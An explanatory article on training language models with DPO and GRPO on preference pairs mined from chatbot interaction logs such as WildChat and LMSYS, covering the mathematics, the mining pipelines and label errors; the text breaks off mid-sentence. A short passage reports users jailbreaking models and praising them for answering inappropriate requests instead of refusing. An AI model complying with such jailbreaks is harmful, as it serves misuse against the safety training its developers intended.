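# Direct Preference Optimisation and Related Methods on Noisy, Implicitly Labelled Interaction Logs

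## What are DPO, GRPO and interaction logs?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods of adjusting a language model that has already learned to predict text, so that people like its responses better. Both developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of techniques that became widely known with ChatGPT. They were first tested on data prepared for the purpose. DPO used pairs of responses already labelled with a preference, and GRPO used mathematics questions.

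An interaction log is the stored record of what users asked a deployed model, what the model replied, and what the users wrote or did next. Users seldom say which of two answers they prefer, but they may rephrase the request, complain, copy the answer into a document, or close the window. An implicit label is a judgement of a response that a developer infers from such behaviour rather than from a user's rating or comparison. Whether implicit labels can replace stated preferences depends a good deal on the mathematics of DPO and GRPO, which both simplify an older method.

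### From human comparisons to a trained model

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Training makes responses that people like more probable, and the difficulty is finding out which responses those are.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the OpenAI pipeline that became the usual pattern. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, gave them detailed instructions, and had them rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Each pair is a curated comparison, meaning two responses to one prompt, ranked by a recruited annotator following instructions. The higher-ranked response is the chosen response ($y^+$ below) and the other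 is the rejected response ($y^-$).

The next stage fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$ meant to predict how much people would like the response. Annotators supply rankings and no numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind (chess ratings rest on the same idea):

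$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all the pairs.

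The Bradley-Terry model allows for some disagreement between annotators. Ouyang and colleagues' trained annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy. Curated comparisons are therefore noisy too, but under the model most of the noise should fall on nearly tied pairs, where a wrong choice matters little.

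In the last stage an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and beta ($\beta$) controls how strongly drift is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the policy repeatedly generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. PPO also trains a value model, which estimates partway through a response how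 much reward to expect, bringing the number of large networks that must be kept running to four.

### How DPO does without the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to target the same penalised objective with a single ordinary classification loss. The derivation takes four steps.

Begin with the optimum. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

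$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

This follows because rearranging the objective gives a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the right-hand side, plus a term that does not involve $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy therefore multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so calculating it would take far too much computation.

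Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

so the reward is now a log-ratio of two policies plus a nuisance term. Substitute this into Bradley-Terry. The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses because they answer the same prompt, so the nuisance term cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference written entirely in terms of policies.

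The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the annotators' choices just as one would fit a reward model:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)$$

The margin $m$ is how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference policy does, scaled by beta.

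An invented pair shows the arithmetic. The entries are log-probabilities of whole responses, which are large negative numbers because a response contains many words.

| Response | Reference policy | Policy in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −38 | +4 |
| Rejected | −40 | −46 | −6 |

With beta at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the margin is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1. Then $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Before training, both differences and the margin were zero and the loss was 0.69, so the policy has improved on this pair. The loss depends only on the change from the reference policy, so it doesn't matter that the reference gave the rejected response the higher probability. With beta at 0.5, their setting for summarisation, the same probabilities would give a margin of 5 and a loss of less than 0.01. A higher beta keeps the policy closer to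 the reference because a smaller shift is enough to make the loss small.

Each pair pushes the policy with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. This factor is 0.5 before training, has fallen to 0.27 in the example, and approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks firmly against the label. DPO therefore gives these pairs the most weight, which is sensible as long as the label is right.

The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, describes the mathematics fairly well. DPO still fits a reward to the labels, but that reward is the log-ratio of the two policies rather than a separate model, so nobody can inspect or test it before it shapes the policy.

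The DPO paper tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. After training on human comparisons of summaries, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Developers widely adopted DPO. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. He considers the choice among such algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

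### How GRPO works

GRPO keeps the reinforcement learning and drops a different component. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced it, objects to PPO's value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train, since a reward usually arrives only at the end of a response. GRPO replaces it with an average. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, a scorer gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

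$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 5. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update makes every token (word or piece of a word) of the last response more likely and every token of the others less likely, in proportion to the advantages. A clipping rule from PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy, and GRPO adds a KL penalty against the reference policy directly to the loss. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that many recipes for training reasoning now switch that penalty off.

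Dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences in score into large updates when all the scores in a group are close together. If the four scores were 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6, the best response would still get an advantage of +1.41, nearly as much as the clear winner in the first group. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason. Lambert points out that this weakens the signal from hard problems where only one or two attempts succeed.

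*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions and scored them with a trained reward model. Training on these scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. When a question has a correct answer, a program that checks for it can replace the reward model.

DPO trains on ranked pairs of responses, which can all be collected before training starts, and the policy generates nothing new during training. Instead of pairs, GRPO needs prompts and a scorer that can assign a number to any response the policy generates, thousands of times an hour. A log can supply the prompts, but it contains no user reactions to the newly generated responses.

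### What a log entry lacks

If a user asks for a cover letter, receives one, and replies "shorter, and leave out my last job", the log contains a prompt, one response and a complaint.

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt because $Z(x)$ cancels only when the reward of one response is subtracted from that of the other. To build a mined pair, the log's counterpart of a curated comparison, a developer has to find or generate the other response, for instance by asking a model to rewrite the letter as the user wished.

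The logs also lack a stated verdict on each response. Products offer thumbs-up buttons and occasionally show two answers side by side, but Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that users rarely give such explicit feedback. They mostly leave text. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Another 26.51% tried a request again with some feedback, like the message about the cover letter, and 4.77% repeated a request with nothing added. The rest opened a conversation or moved on to something new, which users might do because they were delighted, disgusted or bored.

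Annotators see alternative responses and work from long documents that set priorities and settle corner cases. A user has no instructions and no duty to be fair, and may be testing the model or simply mistaken. However, a user who asks for a cover letter knows its purpose, while Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their annotators had not written the prompts and could misread what the writer wanted.

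Finally, the response in the log often comes from an older model. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, in which the replies came mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. For anyone training another model today, these replies are off-policy data, meaning that they come from a different model or an earlier version of the one being trained. On-policy data are responses from the current version of the model in training. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses in a pair from the reference policy. When they had to reuse comparisons of another model's responses, they first trained their starting model to imitate the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

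How much staleness hurts is less clear than this advice suggests. Lambert's *Preference Data* reports a common belief that comparisons should come from a model closely related to the one being trained, but says that this need is poorly documented. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, were trained on pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a tiny Qwen model wrote every rejected one. This suggests that an old reply is usable if the contrast between the two responses in a pair is informative, but a log does not guarantee that contrast.

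### Why developers want logs anyway

Curated comparisons are expensive and slow. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with batches arriving over about six weeks and part of the early ones discarded. A deployed model accumulates conversations without that expense. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered a million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. At the rate Jin and colleagues measured, a log of that size contains well over half a million messages with feedback on a reply, and commercial logs are much larger.

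Heavy traffic in an interaction log may not all be conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later release of WildChat that runs to July 2025 and contains huge spikes in daily traffic. The analysis stops before September 2024 to avoid most of what looked like non-conversational activity.

Interaction logs also capture real people doing real tasks. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue that annotated datasets record the opinions of annotators in unnatural situations and grow only with the labelling budget. They also measured how varied the requests are by converting 500 examples from each dataset into numerical vectors and averaging the distances between them. WildChat scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for HH-RLHF, an early annotated dataset from Anthropic, and 0.848 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. The lead over HelpSteer2 is small, so variety alone would not justify the difficulty of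 using logs.

Behaviour may also carry information that the text of a response does not. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. However, the workers knew they were taking part in a study, and few products track their users' gaze.

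## How are preference pairs mined from a log?

To mine a pair, a developer has to decide which user actions show that a reply was good or bad, and then find another reply to compare it with. A similar task is easier in web search because a results page shows many options at once, so a user who clicks the third link has probably looked at the first two and passed them over. *Query Chains*, a paper on ranking search results, turned such clicks into preferences. It also used rephrased searches, on the assumption that a user who clicked a result after rephrasing would have preferred that result for the earlier search too.

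Chatbots usually show one reply at a time, so there is no rejected alternative on the screen. Chang and colleagues point out that click data barely exist for many of these products. The part of the search approach that carries over is using a later action to judge an earlier response.

### Signals, from most to least explicit

**Thumbs and emoji.** In Meta's assistant, users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the model's messages receive one. The hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI, and users often leave them as a goodbye. Among new users, a rate of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up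 was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and cheerful people may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

Strictly speaking, a heart is an explicit rating, although Han and colleagues call it implicit feedback. It shows that the user approved but not why. The people who give ratings are also unusual. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3% and warn that their opinions are often extreme.

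**Corrections and complaints.** The next message is a much richer source. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such messages into five types. They took the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million conversations with 25 models, and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. In 77 of these they found 101 pieces of feedback:

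- 37 repeated or rephrased the request.
- 24 asked for clarification ("Are you sure?").
- 18 pointed out an error and explained how to fix it.
- 13 pointed out an error and left it there.
- 9 were positive.

They ran a language model over the whole log and extracted 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for every positive. Their explanation is that users get a better answer by correcting a model but gain nothing by thanking it.

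Jin and colleagues, who call their method reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), found the same imbalance in WildChat data, where 26.51% of user messages were re-attempts with feedback and 1.25% were positive feedback. Most of the others were opening requests (27.07%) or new requests (40.40%). Re-attempts with feedback were more common late in a conversation, making up 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn. They averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for an opening request, but usually contained something usable.

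Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on how it is defined. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o two requests from the same user, without the reply in between, and asked how the later one related to the earlier one. In one of their examples of a re-attempt, a user asked what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes there would interpret it. The user may have found the first answer too thin, or may just have been curious.

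**Repeated requests.** Some users resend a request or press a button to regenerate the reply. This suggests that the reply failed but gives little idea why, and users seldom add the missing detail later. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), only a few users of conversational agents described adding detail when repeated retries failed. A repeat is also not always a complaint. Jin and colleagues' examples of repeats without feedback include a user who had received forty themes for a summer camp and wrote "give me 20 more". The user may have disliked the first forty or liked them and wanted more.

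**Edits.** In a writing assistant or a code editor, users can change the model's text directly or undo a change the model made. Wang and colleagues count edits among the most explicit forms of feedback. Edits are also unusually convenient for building pairs, because the user's version can serve as the chosen response and the model's as the rejected one. Chat transcripts rarely contain edits. If someone pastes a cover letter into a document and fixes it there, the chat doesn't record the changes.

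**Copying, staying and leaving** are the least explicit signals. Public logs such as WildChat consist of transcripts, so they don't record copying, but companies can see more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal Meta tried was whether the user sent another message within ten minutes, which it took as a sign of an engaging reply. Han and colleagues mention returning the next day as another possible signal.

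When the product is a character to chat with, staying in the conversation is a reasonable sign of enjoyment. In an assistant for office work, another message within ten minutes may well be a complaint, and Jin and colleagues think that satisfied users often end the conversation. A developer therefore can't assume that such a signal means the same thing in different products.

### The WildFeedback pipeline

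*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-documented method for mining DPO pairs from transcripts and applies it to 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat.

They began with written criteria, or rubrics, for recognising signals of user satisfaction (SAT) and dissatisfaction (DSAT). They adapted the rubrics slightly from an earlier method called SPUR, which repeatedly prompts GPT-4 to find general patterns in conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. The few rated conversations thus help to label the far larger number of unrated ones.

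Each kind has nine rubrics. The SAT rubrics are gratitude, learning, compliance (the user follows the model's advice), praise, personal details, humour, acknowledgement, positive closure, and "getting there" (the user sees progress but isn't fully satisfied). The DSAT rubrics appear below, with the share of dissatisfaction labels that human annotators assigned to each in a sample of 50 conversations.

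| DSAT rubric | What the user does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Asks for changes to the reply, or keeps asking similar questions | 50.36% |
| Factual error | Points out a mistake or contradiction | 18.55% |
| Negative feedback | Expresses frustration, annoyance or anger | 9.64% |
| Style | Wants a different tone, length or format | 6.99% |
| Insufficient detail | Wants more specific information | 5.54% |
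| Unrealistic expectation | Won't accept what the model cannot do | 4.82% |
| Ignored | Implies that the reply missed the request | 3.86% |
| No engagement | Doesn't answer the model's questions | 0.24% |
| Lower quality | Finds the service worse than before or than other tools | 0% |

Half of the apparent dissatisfaction in this sample therefore consists of requests for revision. Some of those users were unhappy, but others were presumably drafting in stages.

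GPT-4o then reads each conversation and labels every user turn. For each turn, it writes a short summary, records the topic and the user's intent, lists any SAT and DSAT rubrics that apply, and marks whether the turn is feedback, a refinement, a continuation or a new topic. The labels are imperfect, but they can be used to search the log.

Next, GPT-4 processes the conversations with signals again. It identifies the turn in which the user first made the request and lists the user's preferences in full sentences, such as a preference for concise and direct answers. Shi and colleagues require these preferences to come from the user's feedback, so the list summarises what the user turned out to want.

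The last step assembles the pair. The prompt is the conversation up to the reply that drew the complaint, and that reply becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 writes the chosen response to the same prompt, with the list of preferences in its system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). Because some users want harmful things, Shi and colleagues also instruct GPT-4 to keep the response safe, and they use OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations.

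The yield was modest for a log of this size. GPT-4 found at least one SAT signal in 5,447 conversations and at least one DSAT signal in 13,582. Together these make up the roughly 12.8% of conversations that Shi and colleagues report as containing signals, although this sum counts conversations with both kinds twice. The 13,582 conversations contained 27,711 dissatisfied utterances, or 4.4% of all utterances. Jin and colleagues classed far more of the same log, 26.51% of messages, as re-attempts with feedback, and the gap would remain wide even if half of the utterances were the model's own. The pipeline produced 20,281 pairs from this material.

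Shi and colleagues also made on-policy versions, in which the model to be trained writes both responses. The model answers the prompt once without the user's preferences, which gives the rejected response, and once with them, which gives the chosen one. They had GPT-4 check 500 pairs, using the preferences as a checklist. By this check, over 70% of the chosen responses written by GPT-4 fitted the user's preferences, compared with about half of those written by the smaller models. They then discarded the on-policy pairs that failed the check, leaving between 9,194 and 11,509 depending on the model. They kept all of the GPT-4 pairs, so a fair number of those probably have a chosen response that would fail the same check.

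### Four pairs from one log entry

In WildFeedback's GPT-4 version, the chosen response comes from a model that is given a summary of the user's complaint and is often stronger than the model that wrote the logged response. Other methods separate these two changes or make only one of them.

Four common methods would each build a different preference pair from the following invented conversation. A user asks for a message telling their landlord that the boiler has broken. The model writes a formal 200-word letter that cites the tenancy agreement. The user replies that the landlord is a friend and two lines will do. The model apologises and writes a two-line note, and the user leaves.

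| Method | Rejected response | Chosen response | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The formal letter | The two-line note already in the log | The model's second attempt was better |
| Guided rewrite | The formal letter | A short, friendly message by a model that has read the letter and the complaint | The complaint was reasonable and the rewrite dealt with it |
| Stronger model | The formal letter | A better formal letter by a stronger model that saw only the request | The stronger model's answer is better, whatever the user disliked |
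| Ranked samples | The lower-scoring of two new letters by the policy | The higher-scoring one | The scorer's taste matches the user's |

The **before-and-after** method, which pairs an earlier response with a later one, takes the least work because the log already contains both. Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose it for rephrased requests and state that it assumes the later response is better. Keeping only the pairs where the log confirms this leaves very little data. In a version of WildFeedback with 88,920 conversations, Wang and colleagues found only 491 in which the user went from dissatisfied to satisfied after a revision. The boiler conversation would not qualify because the user left without replying.

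*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the reply after a complaint is better than the one before it. The study took 1,000 exchanges with negative feedback from each of two real logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and used a reward model to compare the two replies. When the reward model could see the complaint, it preferred the later reply in 58% of the LMSYS cases and 74% of the WildChat cases. The older and weaker models in LMSYS often failed to fix what the user had objected to. When the reward model saw only the original request, it preferred the later reply in 25% of the LMSYS cases.

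The drop to 25% matters because DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. The two-line note replied to both the request and the complaint, but to build the pair, a developer has to attach it to the request alone. The policy then learns that a two-line note is the better answer to a request for a message to a landlord, even though nothing in that request shows that the landlord is a friend. It may also learn to open with an apology for an earlier letter that isn't in the prompt.

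In a **guided rewrite**, a model revises the original reply in light of the complaint. Jin and colleagues instruct it not to mention the feedback, which removes the stray apology, and not to make the reply much longer unless the user asked for that. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses one prompt to turn the user's follow-ups into clear rules, ignoring small talk and unrelated questions, and another to revise the initial answer according to a suggestion. For the boiler message, the rules might be "write two lines" and "use a friendly tone". Wang and colleagues generate a new chosen response in each training round by having the current policy answer again given the complaint, while the logged reply stays as the rejected response.

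A rewrite still depends on information that the original request lacked. In Liu and colleagues' LMSYS comparisons, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites beat the original replies 89% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 61% when it was not. Jin and colleagues partly address this by adding to the training prompt a persona that summarises up to five preferences from the user's message history. If the user often asks for short, casual messages, the persona gives the policy some basis for writing one. They also use a reward model to filter the pairs.

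To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced all the replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Oddly, this means the users never saw the replies that became the rejected responses. If Llama's letter to the landlord was already short and friendly, the user's complaint about formality would not apply to it.

**Stronger model.** A developer can also take the complaint as a sign that the reply was weak and ask a stronger model to answer the request from scratch. GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers beat the original LMSYS replies 81% of the time with the complaint visible and 86% without it. Such pairs avoid the problem of hidden information, since both responses answer the same request. But when Liu and colleagues did the same for randomly chosen replies, the fresh answers won 88% of the time. The replies that drew complaints were therefore no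 easier to beat than random ones, and most of the contrast in such a pair seems to come from the gap between the two models.

Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini's guided rewrites with its fresh answers. The reward model scored the rewrites higher only 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% when it did not. This suggests that reading the complaint added little when a stronger model wrote the response. However, the reward model may undervalue a two-line note that the user would have liked. Liu and colleagues used the new responses for imitation rather than for DPO, so their comparisons test the responses that make up these pairs, not the effect of training on the pairs.

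**Ranked samples.** The last method does not require a complaint from the user. Jin and colleagues had Llama write 64 responses to a request, scored them with a reward model that also saw the user's persona, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Both responses are on-policy, and the method works for opening and new requests, which together make up about two thirds of the messages in their WildChat analysis. The user's reaction to a particular reply can affect the pair only through the persona, and has no effect if the reward model is a general one.

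For the boiler message, much therefore depends on how well the scorer predicts this user's preferences. In a random sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues inferred that 84.5% preferred serious, formal responses and 4.9% casual ones. Given two formal letters, a scorer tuned to the typical user would probably rate the more polished one higher, even though this user wanted neither.

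## In what ways are mined labels wrong?

To build any pair from the boiler conversation, a developer has to guess that "two lines will do" was a complaint, that the complaint was fair, and that the replacement would have pleased the user more. A log also contains many replies that drew no reaction, and labelling those means guessing what the silence meant. Collecting more conversations corrects only some of the resulting mistakes.

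### Misread messages

Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against those of human annotators on 50 WildChat conversations, which contained more than 500 utterances. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | Satisfaction | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, GPT-4o with humans | 0.69 | 0.50 |
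| Kappa, humans with one another | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o's precision | 73.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o's recall | 73.6% | 48.4% |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of messages that should have been flagged and were. Annotators reading other people's conversations agreed only moderately about whether the user was dissatisfied. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but its recall was only half when measured against the dissatisfaction they settled on after discussing their differences.

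Precision matters more than recall here, because a false alarm creates a wrong pair, while a missed complaint only loses one. The 83.3% precision may not carry over to the whole log, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when real complaints are rarer. The figures in the table and GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 81.8% imply that it flagged about 17% of the messages in the sample as dissatisfied. In the full log that share was only about half as large, assuming that users wrote half of the utterances.

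Liu and colleagues annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, then asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. Their own prompt, which included worked examples, reached 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. The older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2024 study had higher precision (76.0%) but lower recall (27.0%). On short excerpts built around feedback that annotators had already found, the new prompt reached 100% precision and 69.2% recall, so tests on such excerpts can overstate how well a detector works on ordinary conversation. When GPT-4o-mini also had to tell complaints from praise in the full conversations, only 30% of the messages it labelled negative were actually negative.

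These tests compare a model's judgement with that of other readers, who may also be wrong about the user. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a reply, so random guessing would score 17.8% on the study's measure, which is precision averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it read only the user's message, and 19.9%, barely better than guessing, when it also read the reply that the user was reacting to. The best result from any method was 33.2%. The dataset is small and the scores varied by several points between random splits, but many dissatisfied users evidently wrote messages that did not reveal their dissatisfaction.

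One of Saito and colleagues' examples suggests why the extra context hurt. ChatGPT had explained how to write a search function, and the user's next message was a line of code that did not follow from the explanation. The GPT-based detectors treated the change of subject as a sign of dissatisfaction, though the user had not marked the reply as unsatisfactory. Users may change the subject because they are dissatisfied or because they have what they need.

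Some messages are ambiguous even to a careful reader, so their labels depend on how the categories are defined. WildFeedback treats a user's request for more specific information as a sign of dissatisfaction. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) mined the same log but treated relevant follow-up questions as a sign of positive engagement. A user who asks "and how would that work for a flat with no gas?" could therefore count against the reply in WildFeedback and in its favour in WildReward.

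### Silence read as dislike

Most messages contain no feedback on the previous reply. Peng and colleagues used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Signals such as copying are also sparse, because a product records when a user copies a reply but not when a user reads it, likes it and moves on.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem in a short equation:

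$$Y = Y^{*}\times T$$

$Y^{*}$ is 1 if the reply satisfied the user and 0 otherwise. $T$ is 1 if the user was disposed to act on a satisfying reply, for instance by copying it, and 0 otherwise. The log records only their product, $Y = Y^{*}T$. A copied reply must have $Y^{*}=1$ and $T=1$, but an uncopied one may have failed to satisfy the user, or satisfied a user who had no reason to copy it.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, 600 of which satisfy the user, and users copy 30% of the satisfying replies and none of the others. The log then contains 180 copied replies and 820 uncopied ones, including 420 that satisfied the user. A developer who labelled every uncopied reply as bad would mislabel 51% of them.

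If users were equally willing to copy every satisfying reply, the copying rate would always be 30% of the satisfaction rate. Replies that satisfied more people would get more copies, so a developer could still use the copying rate to compare replies. Wang and colleagues argue that willingness varies, since people copy good answers to factual questions into their notes but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat. The next table splits the same 1,000 replies between factual questions and open-ended chat, with invented copying rates of 50% and 10%.

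| | Factual questions | Open chat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Satisfying | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Copied | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Not copied | 350 | 470 | 820 |
| Satisfying but not copied | 150 | 270 | 420 |
| Share of uncopied replies that were satisfying | 43% | 57% | 51% |

Users liked factual answers and chat replies equally, yet they copied 30% of the factual answers and 6% of the chat replies. A reward model trained with copying as the label would score factual answers far higher. This is selection bias, because the replies with a recorded signal are not a fair sample of all replies.

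DPO avoids part of the problem by comparing replies to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that users copy replies to some prompts more than others. But users can also copy one reply to a prompt more than another for reasons other than helpfulness. A neat table is easier to paste into a document than a conversational explanation, so users would copy it more often even if they found the explanation more helpful.

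The equation does not account for users sometimes copying a bad reply. For example, a programmer has to copy faulty code into an editor to discover that it doesn't run. Wang and colleagues tested their bias correction by simulating user actions on annotated datasets, so their results do not show how much copying rates vary in a real product.

Treating silence as approval is no safer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and the model judged that something had gone wrong in 62,557 of them. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failures and clear signs in 12%. Many of the conversations had only one user message, which left little room for a complaint, but half of the failures in longer conversations were also invisible. In some invisible failures, the user accepted a confident wrong answer. Because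 a model made these judgements, some of the silent users may have been content with replies that it counted as failures.

### Praise for the wrong thing

Even explicit praise can be a misleading label, because users sometimes praise a model for doing something that its developer wants to prevent. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of user requests from two logs, LMSYS and WildChat. From each log they took 1,000 requests that led to positive feedback, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random. In both logs the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing.

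They also scored the requests for quality, using criteria such as how specific a request was and how much domain knowledge it needed. In LMSYS, the average was 0.311 for random requests, 0.231 for those that led to complaints and 0.181 for those that led to praise. Many of the praised replies came from attempts to jailbreak the model (talk it out of its safety training), and the users were encouraging it to go further. In WildChat, where people mostly brought everyday tasks, requests that led to praise scored slightly above average (0.331 against 0.314). LMSYS came from a site where people go to test models, so its users' praise is less trustworthy.

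Complaints can mislead in the same direction. Peng and colleagues found users giving negative feedback when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. But Liu and colleagues found refusals in only about 2.5% of LMSYS replies and under 1% of WildChat replies, and replies that drew complaints were no more likely than the rest to be refusals. Most complaints are therefore about something other than a refusal, but those that do follow a refusal are often unsuitable for training.

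Sincere approval can also be uninformed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared responses to clinical cases and found that the ones people or models would pick in pairwise comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria and were systematically longer. The study used direct comparisons rather than a log, but a user who thanks a chatbot for medical advice has no better way to check that advice than the people in those comparisons.

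### A later reply that is no better

The before-and-after method assumes that the reply after a complaint is better than the one before it, but Liu and colleagues' comparisons cast doubt on that. Their reward model's scores contradicted the before-and-after label on 42% of the LMSYS pairs, even when its input included the complaint. When the input included only the original request, the later reply scored higher in just 29% of the WildChat pairs.

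Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, state the assumption more carefully. Their method adjusts a model's internal activations to suit a particular user, based on how replies changed after that user's feedback in earlier conversations. It relies on the premise that
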